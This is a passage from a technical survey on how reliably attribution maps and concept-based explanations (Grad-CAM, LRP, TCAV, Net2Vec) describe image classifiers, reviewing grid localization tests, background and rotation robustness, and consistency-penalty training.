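To test whether a map follows the class, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, joined four ImageNet pictures of different classes into a 2 by 2 grid. They ran the grid through VGG11 and ResNet18 as one large picture, computed the map for the class of one cell and scored it by

L = positive attribution in that cell / positive attribution in the whole grid.

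A perfect map scores 1 and a uniform map scores 0.25. The test used only pictures that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence when shown individually, so that each cell would contain strong evidence for its own class and little for the others.

A grid cell that shows another class can still contain real evidence for the target class. In a grid with two breeds of dog, the occlusion map for one breed marked both dogs, because features that the breeds share raised that breed's score. If the first dog contributes 10 to its breed's score and the second contributes 4, a correct map gets a localization score of only 10/14 = 0.71.

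Rao and colleagues therefore built a variant, DiFull, in which the other cells cannot influence the explained score. Each picture passes through the convolutional layers separately, and each cell has its own copy of the classification layer, which takes input only from that cell. Any attribution to other cells is an error. They also put pictures of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right cells, to catch methods that mark everything resembling the class.

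*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2023) added LRP and extended the tests to seven convolutional networks. The table summarises both studies. The last column gives the results at the layer where each method normally works.

| Method | Ordinary grid, input layer | Ordinary grid, last convolutional layer | Disconnected cells |
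|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, positive contributions only | High | High | Near perfect |
| Integrated gradients, input times gradient | Close to uniform | High | Near perfect |
| Occlusion | Mixed | Better than at the input | High |
| Grad-CAM | Below uniform | High | Marks both copies of the repeated class |
| RISE | Poor | Poor | Poor |

Gradient methods pass the disconnected test because the gradient is zero for pixels that cannot affect the class score. Meaningless noise inside the right cell would also pass, so Rao and colleagues call a high score on the test necessary but not sufficient. LRP's result is not guaranteed in the same way, because LRP depends on the network's structure. They were able to construct an equivalent network in which LRP gave high attribution to pixels that had no influence.

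Grad-CAM fails because it averages gradients over the whole grid. In a ResNet, the last feature maps for the grid have 14 × 14 = 196 positions, and the explained score depends only on the 49 in the top-left cell. The gradient for feature map k is wₖ/49 at those positions and zero elsewhere, so its average is wₖ/196. Grad-CAM applies this weight at every position, including those of the bottom-right picture. If the top-left and bottom-right pictures activate the network equally and the others contribute nothing, L is 0.5. LayerCAM avoids the error because it weights each position by its own gradient.

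This fault can affect Grad-CAM in networks whose later layers treat positions differently, but not in an ordinary ResNet, where the gradient is the same at every position.

### The effect of the layer

Grad-CAM normally explains only the last step of the network, while integrated gradients explain all of it. When Rao and colleagues applied both at the last convolutional layer, the two methods localised the class about equally well.

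For a ResNet, this agreement follows mathematically, because the class score is a weighted sum of the last convolutional layer's activations plus a constant. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline therefore equal input times gradient. Summing either one over the feature maps gives Grad-CAM's map before it drops the negative values, up to a constant factor. L ignores negative values, so all three methods get the same score. The VGG networks have further layers after the last convolutional layer, so the agreement there is more informative.

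The low scores at the input layer make grainy maps look worse than they are. Suppose half the pixels in the right cell score 1.1 and half score −1, while in the other three cells half score 1 and half −1. All the net attribution is in the right cell, but L is only 1.1/(1.1 + 3) = 0.27. Blurring cancels the opposing scores and pushes L towards 1. On VGG11, heavily blurred integrated gradients at the input scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer, even though the former explain the whole network. Blurring did not improve input times gradient on ResNet18, or on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, which rescales activations around zero. Rao and colleagues suspect that this rescaling scrambles the signs of the contributions.

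Resolution affects other localization tests too. *Playing the network backward* (2026) repeated the pointing game after averaging every map over cells of 16 by 16 pixels, and the leading methods' scores moved closer together. LIME and Kernel SHAP had benefited from a rule that counts a hit if any of the highest-scoring pixels lies on the object, because their highest-scoring area is a whole superpixel, any part of which can overlap the object.

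LRP's lead depends on its settings. One common rule uses a parameter γ to give positive contributions extra weight. Rao and colleagues found that LRP localized poorly with γ at 0.01 or lower, particularly at the input, but well with γ = 0.25 or purely positive propagation. They explain that suppressing negative contributions preserves the signs assigned at the last layer, so a map that is well placed at that layer stays well placed down to the pixels. Suppressing these contributions also means that the map leaves out part of what the network computes.

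### Why maps for different classes look alike

Explaining a different class in an ordinary classifier changes only the weights that the last layer applies to its input features. The edges, textures and parts that the earlier layers detected remain the same. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) conclude in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* that similar maps for different classes should therefore not be surprising.

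Some methods lose even the difference between classes that the last layer makes. Grad-CAM at the input layer is an extreme case, because the only feature maps there are the three colour channels, and the class can influence the map only through their three weights. The map is a weighted sum of the channels, so nearly every edge in the picture remains visible. In the grid tests, such maps highlighted edges in all four cells, whatever the class.

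Guided backpropagation gives a similar result, since discarding negative signals can give an edge the same score for two rival classes. Positive-only rules can also make different starting signals converge when repeated over many layers. Suppose each layer turns a pair of signals (a, b) into (2a + b, a + 2b) on the way back. One class starts with (1, 0) and another with (0, 1). After three layers, they become (14, 13) and (13, 14), which would look almost identical as maps. If the cross-connections are negative, so that (a, b) becomes (2a − b, 2b − a), the results are (14, −13) and (−13, 14), and the classes remain easy to tell apart.

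Arras and colleagues cite an earlier analysis that found such convergence in LRP and guided backpropagation, though they saw no harm from it in their own 12-layer network. LRP's success in the grids doesn't rule out convergence. Convolutions pass signals only between nearby positions, so relevance that starts in the top-left cell mostly stays there, and the grid score doesn't measure whether the pattern inside the cell depends on the class.

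Softmax training can leave another shared component in the gradient maps. Adding the same function t(x) to every class score doesn't change the probabilities, but it adds ∇t(x) to every class's gradient map. If t responds strongly to outlines, every map will mark outlines, and even perfect accuracy on the training labels does not rule this out. Explaining the difference between two class scores, such as S_dog − S_cat, removes t.

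Explaining probabilities also removes it, but causes a problem when there are only two classes. The two probabilities add up to 1, so their gradients are exact opposites, and software that displays absolute values produces the same map for both classes.

### Questions about rendered objects

Arras and colleagues tested whether explanation methods can pick out one object among several. They rendered 10,000 scenes of three to ten cubes, spheres and cylinders on a plain grey surface and generated questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Each of the 39,761 simple questions concerns a single object whose exact pixels are known.

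The model, a Relation Network, differs from an ordinary image classifier in that it answers questions about a picture. Four convolutional layers process the picture, and a separate network processes the question. Further layers combine the question with pairs of positions in the picture and choose one of 28 answers. The model answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

Relevance mass accuracy is the share of total attribution that falls on the target. Relevance rank accuracy is the share of the K pixels with the highest attribution that lie on the target, where K is the number of pixels in the target. For example, if a target has 500 pixels and contains 360 of the top 500, its rank accuracy is 0.72. The table gives averages for correctly answered simple questions. Large targets have more than 1,000 pixels.

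| Method | Mass on target | Rank accuracy | Mass on all objects | Mass on target, large targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Input times gradient | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
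| Deconvolution | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

These scores are best cases, because Arras and colleagues tried several settings and up to ten ways of combining the colour channels, then reported the combination that did best on the same questions. Integrated gradients scored 0.71 with an average-colour baseline but 0.27 with a black one.

The third column of scores helps separate attribution to the background from attribution to the wrong objects. Integrated gradients placed almost no attribution on the background but about a quarter of it on the wrong objects, while LRP placed only 11% there. Grad-CAM placed most of its attribution on the empty surface.

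Object size explains part of Grad-CAM's poor result. For large targets, its rank accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.55, the same as the plain gradient's. Arras and colleagues also blame averaging gradients, which is consistent with the disconnected grids. The layers that combine positions with the question process different parts of the scene differently, so using a single weight per feature map loses information. Grad-CAM's low scores are therefore weak evidence against using it on an ordinary ResNet.

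Guided backpropagation's respectable scores don't transfer easily to ordinary classifiers either. A new question changes the activations after the convolutional layers, so different rectifiers switch off and block the signal to irrelevant objects. Asking a classifier about another class, however, changes no activations. A method's explanations can therefore vary with the question even if they don't vary with the class. This may also explain why the ranking contradicts an earlier test with randomised network weights, which, according to Arras and colleagues, Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed.

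Arras and colleagues doubt that explanations of a single-label classifier should always focus on the right object. Such a network is trained on pictures with one object to recognise, so it never has to assign different objects to different labels. If a picture shows a dog and a cat, the dog's fur may raise the "cat" score, and a faithful "cat" map should then include the dog. They consider this requirement justified for networks trained to give several labels at once. Their objection applies to the ordinary grids, but not to DiFull, where nothing outside the cell can affect the score.

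Tests on single-object photographs don't measure this ability. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) excluded pictures with more than one marked object and ranked Grad-CAM and RISE highest overall across ten convolutional networks, using two localization scores and the insertion and deletion tests. A map that highlights the most conspicuous object for every class can do well on the localization scores, which helps explain why RISE ranked so high in this study but did so poorly in the grids.

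### Classes with strong scene cues

A classifier may recognise some classes mainly by their surroundings. *Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) provides object masks for 15 such classes, including dog sled, hockey puck, snorkel, balance beam and the space bar of a keyboard. People had examined the five internal features that contributed most to each class score in an adversarially trained ResNet-50. They judged 87.4% of these features to be essential to the class across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, but none of the features for these 15 classes.

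Moayeri and colleagues then removed the objects and checked whether other networks still predicted the same label. The comparison set is the 20 ImageNet classes used to build RIVAL10. The table shows results for two convolutional networks when grey boxes replace the objects. Overlap is scored as in the RIVAL10 study, with the Grad-CAM map cut off at half its maximum.

| Network | Pictures | Accuracy, intact | Label kept without object | Grad-CAM overlap |
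|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | Hard ImageNet | 71.8% | 41.4% | 0.17 |
| VGG16 | RIVAL10 classes | 76.7% | 3.0% | 0.30 |
| DenseNet-161 | Hard ImageNet | 57.7% | 30.1% | 0.18 |
| DenseNet-161 | RIVAL10 classes | 78.7% | 3.0% | 0.44 |

The Grad-CAM maps can be correct despite the low overlap. The networks often kept the label when the object was gone, so a faithful map should mark much of the surroundings. Some maps marked the dogs in front of a sled, the gymnast on a beam and the keys above a space bar. The maps for "dog sled" and "husky" could therefore both correctly highlight the same dogs.

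Size complicates the comparison, because overlap scores favour large objects and the objects in Hard ImageNet are smaller and further from the centre. *Corner Cases* (2025) also found stronger background cues for smaller and less central objects in ImageNet more widely. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because howler monkeys and baseball players are fairly large and central. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that dense foliage and the uniform baseball field are easy to recognise.

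The strength of a cue also varies between classes. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) added a little random noise to such cues and measured the loss of accuracy in a ResNet-50. The loss was 46.15% for space bars with noise on the other keys, 41.54% for band-aids with noise on the fingers, and 21.54% for butterflies with noise on the flowers. These figures are all multiples of 1/65, so each probably comes from only 65 pictures and could easily be off by several percentage points.

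A more natural check uses photographs that contain the cue but not the object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected such photographs and compared the class probabilities that networks gave them with those for genuine pictures of the class. The score is the chance that a random genuine picture gets a higher probability than a random cue-only picture, so 1 is ideal. Networks trained only on the standard ImageNet collection relied heavily on the cues. If a class has a low score, attribution maps that never mark the cue would be suspect.

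### What an average over classes hides

Suppose maps for 985 classes have an average overlap of 0.6 with the object, and maps for the other 15 have an average overlap of 0.1. The average over all 1,000 classes is 0.593, which hides the low overlap for the 15 classes. Averages can also hide such failures when methods are compared. A method that is better by 0.01 on the 985 classes and worse by 0.5 on the 15 still has the higher average.

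The choice of pictures can hide failures. The grid tests use only pictures that the network classifies very confidently, so classes on which it is rarely confident contribute few pictures or none. *How to Probe* (2025) uses grids to compare differently trained networks and selects the most confidently classified pictures separately for each one, so the mix of classes may differ between networks.

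Most class-level evidence concerns the classifier rather than the explanation method. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds* found that an object's class strongly affected how sensitive networks were to noise on the object. The main Grad-CAM results in *Hard ImageNet* compare whole collections, and Nourelahi and colleagues average over pictures, so neither shows for which classes a method misrepresents the network. Showing this would require a score for each class that compares the explanation map with the effect of removing the object or the cue, and the number of pictures used to compute that score.

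### Broad and narrow classes

A classifier can use mostly the same evidence for two similar dog breeds. Suppose Grad-CAM gives a dog's face a score of 10 for both breed A and breed B, and gives the flank 4 for A and 1 for B. Both maps peak at the face, although only the flank distinguishes the breeds. A map of the difference, S_A − S_B, gives the face 0 and the flank 3.

A broad label combines the narrow ones. If a network has scores only for breeds, the natural score for "dog" is

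S_dog = log Σ exp(S_breed),

because softmax then gives "dog" the sum of the breeds' probabilities. Its gradient is the average of the breeds' gradients, each weighted by that breed's share of the "dog" probability. The "dog" map is therefore mostly a blend of the maps for the likeliest breeds. If breed A has 95% of the probability and B the rest, the face still scores 10 and the flank about 3.9, almost the same as for A alone. An ordinary map can thus explain why the picture shows a dog while revealing little about the choice of breed.

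Coarse maps make fine distinctions even harder, which may be why Grad-CAM's COSE score was low for ResNet-50 on the 200 bird species. The grid with two dogs is useful but is only one example. Grids made entirely of dog breeds, with disconnected cells, would show how often a method marks the wrong breed when the network cannot have used that breed's cell.

Training on broad labels may also change which image features a network uses. In *Lost in Context*, the ResNet-50 trained on nine broad classes depended more on suitable backgrounds than the one trained on 1,000 narrow classes. Grass may be enough to tell a dog from a fish, but not one terrier from another. However, the two networks were trained on different sets of images, so the breadth of the labels may not be the cause. Training one architecture twice on the same images, once with broad labels and once with narrow ones, would remove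 that difference.

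## Concept-based explanations under the same changes

A list of the concepts in a picture should stay the same when a zebra moves across the frame, turns upside down or stands on snow. But a concept activation vector (CAV) for stripes is learned from a limited set of example pictures, the probe set, so it can also encode the stripes' position, size and surroundings in those pictures. The explanation can then change even though the network uses stripes in the same way as before.

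### The position of a concept

Nicolson and colleagues compute CAVs from a layer's activations flattened into one long list, so each CAV has a separate weight for every feature map at every position. Suppose a single feature map has four positions in a row, and the stripes are always at the first position in the probe set. The linear classifier may then learn the weights (1, 0, 0, 0), which give the activations (1, 0, 0, 0) a score of 1. If the stripes move one position to the right, the activations become (0, 1, 0, 0) and the score falls to 0. Averaging the activations over the four positions before training the classifier removes the problem, because the average activation is 0.25 in both pictures.

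The TCAV score, which counts the pictures for which the gradient of the class score multiplied by the CAV is positive, can change in the same way. Suppose the gradient of the "zebra" score is (0.5, 0, 0, −0.2). Its product with the CAV (1, 0, 0, 0) is 0.5, so the picture counts in favour of stripes. In a network that is exactly invariant to wraparound shifts, moving the zebra one position to the right shifts the gradient to (−0.2, 0.5, 0, 0). The product is then −0.2, and the picture counts against stripes. If the CAV instead has equal weights of 0.25, the product is 0.075 in both positions.

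Such accidents can easily occur with real CAVs. For a 224-pixel picture, the flattened activations of ResNet-50's last stage contain 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers, while Nicolson and colleagues used only 70 pictures per concept in one experiment. Many different vectors separate such a small set from pictures without the concept, and the classifier need not treat all positions alike.

The CAV's spatial norm at each position, √(Σₖ vₖ²), where the sum runs over the feature maps, shows how the CAV depends on position. A position with a norm near zero contributes almost nothing to the TCAV score. One test used Elements, a synthetic dataset in which each image contains four simple objects of known colour, shape, texture, size and position. When the probe set had stripes only on the left, the norms were high only on the left. ImageNet photographs with either the middle or the edges greyed out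 gave a similar result.

When the stripes could be anywhere, the norms were even only when averaged over 30 CAVs. Each CAV was uneven, in a pattern that depended on which random pictures served as examples without stripes. Averaging the TCAV scores of many CAVs should remove part of this effect.

Where a concept appears in the probe images can affect what a user concludes. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network on Elements with classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the TCAV scores of "stripes on the left" and "triangle on the left" were high, while those of the right-hand versions often did not differ significantly from the scores of random vectors. This difference is correct because the class depends on position. On ImageNet, they found a concept whose edge and middle versions gave opposite results for the class "anemone fish", which a user with only one kind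 of probe image would not have noticed.

### Invariant layers

If a layer's activations stay exactly the same when the picture is shifted, any concept classifier that uses only those activations must also give the same answer. Crabbé and van der Schaar prove this for CAVs and for concept activation regions (CARs), which allow a curved boundary between pictures with and without the concept. In their experiments, both kinds of classifier lost invariance when applied to a layer whose activations move with the picture.

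The proof shows that an invariant layer is sufficient but not that it is necessary. A classifier with equal weights at all positions is also invariant on a layer whose activations move. Averaging a linear concept score over all shifts is equivalent to using equal weights. For example, the four shifted versions of the weights (1, 0, 0, 0) average to (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so the weights can be averaged once without running the network on every shifted copy. Crabbé and van der Schaar average yes-or-no outputs, which gives the share of shifted copies in which the classifier detects the concept. CARs needed fewer copies than CAVs to become more invariant.

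The advice to use invariant layers conflicts with TCAV in a ResNet-50. The network has no nearly invariant layer until it averages each feature map over all positions, and from there the gradient of the class score is the same for every picture. Nicolson and colleagues point out that the TCAV score of a single CAV must then be exactly 0 or 1, so they leave out the last convolutional layer. A practical compromise is to average an earlier layer's activations over all positions before training the CAV, but TCAV then cannot test concepts that depend on position, such as dark corners in a photograph of skin.

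A high Inv score, here the share of yes-or-no answers that stay the same, also needs to be compared with chance. If each concept appears in a tenth of all pictures, two unrelated lists of answers would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the concepts on average. A classifier that always answers "absent" would get a perfect score.

### Concepts that occur together

A CAV labelled "red" may also represent other concepts that often appear with red. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement and tested it with three versions of Elements. In the first, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they could have other colours too. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The researchers trained a network on each version and measured the cosine similarity between the CAVs for "red" and "triangle". The similarity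 was not positive in the first version and slightly positive in the second. In the third, it was almost as high as the similarity between two CAVs for the same concept.

CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts often pointed in partly opposite directions. A CAV for "red" then also encodes "not blue" and "not green", so a positive TCAV score for red could come from the absence of blue.

In the second version, "red" got a high TCAV score for the class "striped triangles", although the class is not defined by colour. Nicolson and colleagues consider this score misleading. They argue that the network probably does not use red, because it correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures containing a striped triangle. But these results only show that the network also recognises striped triangles of other colours. A striped red object in this version is always a striped triangle, so a network that uses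 red as additional evidence would make no mistakes. The score may therefore be right. Testing the network on a striped red square, which its training data never contained, would help show whether it uses red.

Photographs have the same ambiguity, with the background in the place of red. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the CAVs most similar to "sidewalk" were those for "bicycle", "road" and "hedge". Nicolson and colleagues attribute the similarity between "sidewalk" and "hedge" to the probe set, in which many of the hedges are next to a path or road. If a hedge in an open field gets a lower concept score, the reason may be that the road is missing.

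### Different answers from different layers

A concept's TCAV score can change with the layer even if the image stays the same. Concept vectors from two layers would be equivalent if adding the first to the earlier layer's activations always had the same effect as adding the second to the later layer's. A rectifier between the layers usually prevents this. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the rectifier's output from 2 to 3, but adding 1 to an activation of −3 leaves the output at 0, so no single change in the later layer matches both cases.

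Nicolson and colleagues found that, in practice, explanations from different layers can contradict each other. In Elements, the concept "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next, although the CAVs identified shapes with more than 93% accuracy in both. In ResNet-50, stripes had a clear positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" only in the last layer tested.

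To measure how common this is, they use

consistency = |2 × (share of layers with a score above the random level) − 1|.

The agreement score is 1 if all layers agree on the direction of a concept's influence on a class and 0 if they are evenly split. With eight layers, a split of six to two gives 0.5. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for ImageNet, but 23% of the combinations of concept and class in Elements and 14% of those in ImageNet scored 0.5 or less. A comparison of TCAV scores for, say, near and distant tigers should therefore cover several layers, because a result from one layer may not hold in the next.

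### New backgrounds

In *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025) tested whether concept vectors still find a concept when the background changes. They used Net2Vec, which learns one weight per feature map and applies the same weights at every position, so its vector, unlike a flattened CAV, cannot give more weight to one side of the picture. Net2Vec outputs a mask that marks where the concept is. The mask is scored by its overlap with the true mask (the area they share divided by the total area they cover together). They also tested a method that learns a separate vector for each picture and averages the vectors.

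They cut out objects of 20 classes from PASCAL VOC photographs and 50 classes from ImageNet and gave them three kinds of new background: a photograph of a scene, a mosaic of eight irregular pieces of scenery, and a picture from an image generator. They discarded scenes in which another network ranked the object's class among its five most likely labels. The results are averages over seven networks: four convolutional networks, two transformers, and the object detector DETR, which combines a ResNet-50 with a transformer.

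The table shows some results for Net2Vec on PASCAL VOC. Each number is the relative change in overlap compared with arbitrary pasted backgrounds, so −20% means a fall from, for example, 0.50 to 0.40. The last column is for the original photographs.

| Concept | Field | Garden | Road | Indoors | Engine room | Original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | +11.3% | −1.5% | −0.2% | −19.9% | −26.9% | +13.0% |
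| Car | +10.9% | +1.8% | −6.8% | −17.8% | −27.5% | −6.2% |
| Train | +14.8% | +0.6% | −4.9% | −22.8% | −32.5% | +12.2% |
| Cow | +8.8% | +1.3% | +0.2% | −19.1% | −17.9% | +14.7% |
| Horse | +8.0% | +1.9% | −0.1% | −12.5% | −15.1% | +7.9% |
| Sheep | +7.0% | +1.1% | +1.2% | −7.4% | −10.4% | +17.5% |
| Cat | −1.9% | −2.5% | +2.1% | +8.4% | −0.3% | +10.6% |
| Potted plant | +0.8% | −16.5% | +2.4% | +2.0% | −10.7% | −0.4% |

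Schwalbe and colleagues warn that concept vectors do worse on road scenes and cite animals on roads as a safety concern. Their results hardly support this for animals. Concept vectors for cows, horses and sheep did about as well on roads as elsewhere, and the loss for red foxes from ImageNet was 0.9% with Net2Vec and 2.4% with the other method. Losses on roads were larger for objects such as boats (10.9%) and street signs (9.7%). With about 20 test pictures per PASCAL VOC concept and no margins of error, differences of one or two per cent mean little.

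Indoor scenes and engine rooms have a much larger effect, but not all of it is bias. Nearly every concept is harder to find in an engine room, which is full of edges and textures. A bias toward familiar surroundings would affect concepts differently on the same background. Indoors, cats gain 8.4% while cows lose 19.1%, which fits where people usually photograph them.

The score for potted plants probably drops in gardens for a simpler reason. The gardens contain real plants, but the true mask covers only the pasted one, so a concept vector scores lower when it correctly marks the real plants too. Schwalbe and colleagues acknowledge that their filter can miss such objects.

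A weaker response on a new background can come from the probe set or from the network. If the probe set shows cows only on grass, the concept vector may include grass. If the network itself responds less to a cow indoors, even a perfect probe set won't help. To separate the two causes, Schwalbe and colleagues also trained concept vectors on pictures with randomised backgrounds. This removes the first cause, so any remaining drop in response suggests that the network is responsible.

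The new vectors did better on pasted backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original photographs. One replacement background per picture was enough, and simple pasting worked about as well as the mosaics, so the remedy takes little extra work. But part of the gain may come from the pasting, because the new vectors were trained on images with cut-out edges. Testing them on photographs of real cows in unusual places would show how much of the gain remains without those edges.

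Schwalbe and colleagues also found that vectors trained on different backgrounds pointed in clearly different directions. They attribute this to the backgrounds, but their comparison lacks a control. Two vectors trained on different random pictures of the same kind would also differ, and only the difference beyond that could come from the background.

### Large and small objects

Schwalbe and colleagues list object size among the known biases of concept vectors, but their experiments do not vary it. The way concept scores work suggests at least two reasons for this bias.

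One reason a classifier can miss a concept in a smaller object is that it averages activations over positions, the same step that protects against shifts. Suppose stripes produce an activation of 1 in every cell they cover on a 7-by-7 grid. A zebra covering 25 cells gives an average of 25/49 = 0.51, while a distant one covering four cells gives 0.08. If the threshold for the average is 0.25, the classifier finds stripes only in the first picture. Taking the largest activation instead would give 1 for both, but a single stray response would be enough to report stripes.

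The concept itself also changes size. A zebra at twice the distance has stripes half as wide in the image, which may activate different filters. A concept vector trained only on close-ups of striped cloth may represent wide stripes and miss narrow ones, even if the network recognises both. Training a second vector on pictures with narrow stripes can test this. If the second vector is accurate at the same layer, the network does represent narrow stripes, and the first vector was too specific.

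Net2Vec avoids the averaging problem because it classifies each position separately, but its overlap score favours large objects, as it does for Grad-CAM maps. A lower overlap for small objects therefore does not by itself show that the concept vector depends on size.

Elements would allow a direct test of how object size affects a CAV because its software sets the size of every object. The published experiments used objects between 48 and 80 pixels wide in pictures 256 pixels wide and did not compare sizes. Training a CAV on shapes of one size and applying it to the same shapes at another would separate the effect of size from the effects of background and position.

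### Rotated teapots

*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (2025) tested concept explanations under in-plane rotation, using a VGG16 trained to distinguish teapots from vases. It treated each of the 512 feature maps in one layer as a concept, whether or not a person could name it. A version of LRP that follows one feature map at a time measured how much each concept contributed to the result.

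The method pairs a picture of a teapot with the picture of a vase that produces the most similar internal activations in the network. It then lists the concepts that appear in only one of the two, such as a spout. The test measured the length of this list before and after rotating the picture by 10 or 180 degrees or overlaying it with random noise.

The paper divides the concepts into four groups, each of which accounts for a quarter of the total relevance. The median number of concepts was 17 in the most relevant group and 40, 78 and 100 in the next three. The paper concludes that more relevant concepts lead to shorter explanations, but the grouping produces much of this pattern, because it takes only a few strong concepts to make up the first quarter of the relevance and many weak ones to make up the last.

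The next table gives the average difference in list length for each change, in standard deviations. These values are calculated from the published test statistics, assuming the tests included all 943 pictures. An asterisk marks p < 0.05. The table omits the direction of each difference because the paper is inconsistent about whether the lists became longer or shorter.

| Relevance of the concepts | Rotation by 180° | Rotation by 10° | Noise |
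|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 0.06 | 0.18* | 0.84* |
| Strong | 0.06 | 0.11* | 0.59* |
| Low | 0.06 | 0.08* | 0.43* |
| Very low | 0.12* | 0.01 | 0.46* |

A small rotation matters more than turning the picture upside down, which seems odd. The paper suggests that some important concepts, such as a vertical handle, look the same upside down but not at a slight angle. Another possible reason is that only the smaller rotation mixes neighbouring pixels and cuts off the corners. The lists also change strongly when noise is added, which supports this second reason because it shows that fine detail affects them. Rotating the picture by 10 degrees and back would separate the two explanations, because it would blur the picture without changing its angle. The effects of rotation are small, and several are statistically significant only because there were so many pictures.

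List length is a poor measure of stability because it would not change if 17 concepts on a list were replaced by 17 others. The paper acknowledges that it did not examine which concepts changed. Counting the shared concepts would be a better test, and chance agreement would hardly affect it, since two random selections of 17 from 512 concepts share only about 0.6 concepts on average.

Turning the object can hide part of it, such as a spout that disappears behind the pot, so the list of concepts should change. A concept should return when its part of the surface comes back into view, which CAVE's training is meant to ensure.

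### The choice of probe pictures

A concept explanation can also differ between two runs on the same picture and the same network. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that different probe sets can lead to different explanations of one network, and Soni and colleagues found that the results depend on the random choice of pictures without the concept (both cited by Nicolson and colleagues). Researchers have to measure this variation before they test the effect of rotation or background. If TCAV scores for stripes range from 0.6 to 0.8 across 30 random sets, a change from 0.7 to 0.75 after a rotation is no evidence of an effect.

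Nicolson and colleagues show how much a CAV can depend on its negative examples, the pictures without the concept. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect melanoma and computed CAVs for features that dermatologists look for, such as regular or irregular blood vessels. With random skin pictures as negatives, the CAVs were only 50 to 65% accurate. With pictures that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75%, but opposite concepts now often had the most similar vectors. For example, the CAV for regular vessels had a positive similarity only with the one for irregular vessels.

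Their explanation is that the two concepts share the same negative examples. Suppose, for example, that a CAV is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, and that the averages for regular vessels, irregular vessels and no vessels are mutually perpendicular unit vectors p, q and n. The two CAVs are then p − n and q − n. Their dot product is 1, which comes entirely from the shared n, and each has length √2, so their cosine similarity is 0.5.

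Signals unrelated to the concept can also distort a CAV, as with the suppressor variables in the background tests. Suppose one activation is the concept plus the background brightness, and another is only the background brightness. The best weights for detecting the concept are again (1, −1), but adding the concept to a picture changes the activations by (1, 0). If the class score is twice the first activation plus three times the second, adding the concept raises it by 2. But the directional derivative along the CAV, (1, −1), is 2 − 3 = −1, so TCAV counts the concept as evidence against the class.

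If every picture in the probe set had the same background brightness, the classifier would not need to subtract anything. The CAV can therefore change with the backgrounds in the probe set even if the network processes the concept the same way on all of them. Using the difference between the average activations with and without the concept instead gives (1, 0) in this example, but that difference also includes anything else that differs on average between the two sets of pictures.

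### Consistent scores from inaccurate concept vectors

The melanoma experiment also shows that a stable concept explanation can be wrong. Many of the medical concepts had TCAV scores that agreed across layers, whichever negative examples Nicolson and colleagues used. The scores also matched what a dermatologist would expect, with irregular features counting as evidence for melanoma. Yet some of the CAVs recognised their own concept barely better than chance, and the more accurate ones confused opposite concepts. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that neither group of CAVs can produce meaningful TCAV scores.

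The statistical test in TCAV does not detect when a CAV represents the wrong concept, because it only checks whether the CAV's scores differ from those of random vectors. A vector that represents "dark lesion" instead of "irregular vessels" would pass easily if the network uses darkness. Its score would probably also stay the same when the image is rotated.

A test of faithfulness has to change the concept in the picture and record how the class score changes. With Elements, a striped triangle can be replaced with a plain one while everything else stays the same. If the score for "striped triangles" falls, a positive directional derivative for stripes was right for that picture. Repeating the replacement after moving the triangle, enlarging it or changing the objects around it would show whether the network's use of stripes had changed. A TCAV score that stays the same while the effect of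 the replacement changes is stable but unfaithful. This test is harder with photographs, because removing a zebra's stripes without altering its outline or leaving traces of editing requires a good image generator, which can itself add new cues.

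## Training classifiers to give consistent explanations

The methods described so far, such as Wróbel and colleagues' averaging of a map over transformed copies of a picture, explain a network without changing it. Another approach changes the network itself so that its maps follow the picture more closely. Ordinary training on altered pictures did little for this in Tětková and Hansen's experiments, so several groups have added a penalty for inconsistent maps.

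If T is a transformation that preserves the label, such as a mirror reflection, training then minimises

loss = classification error + λ × d(e(Tx), Te(x)),

where d is the difference between the map of the transformed picture and the transformed map of the original, both for the same class. The weight λ sets how much consistency counts. Nobody has to mark the correct map, because the network's map for one picture serves as the target for the other.

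### Penalties on CAM and Grad-CAM maps

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to photographs of people with labels such as "hat" and "sunglasses" in *Visual Attention Consistency under Image Transforms for Multi-Label Image Classification*. They computed a CAM map for every label and used the average squared difference as d. The table shows ResNet-50's mean average precision, which measures how well the network ranks pictures with a label above those without it. The network scored 83.4% with ordinary training.

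| Transformation | Added to the training data | With the map penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shift by 32 pixels | 83.7% | 83.9% |
| Rotation by 90° | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| Shrinking from 224 to 192 pixels | 83.9% | 85.6% |
| Mirror reflection | 84.2% | 86.3% |

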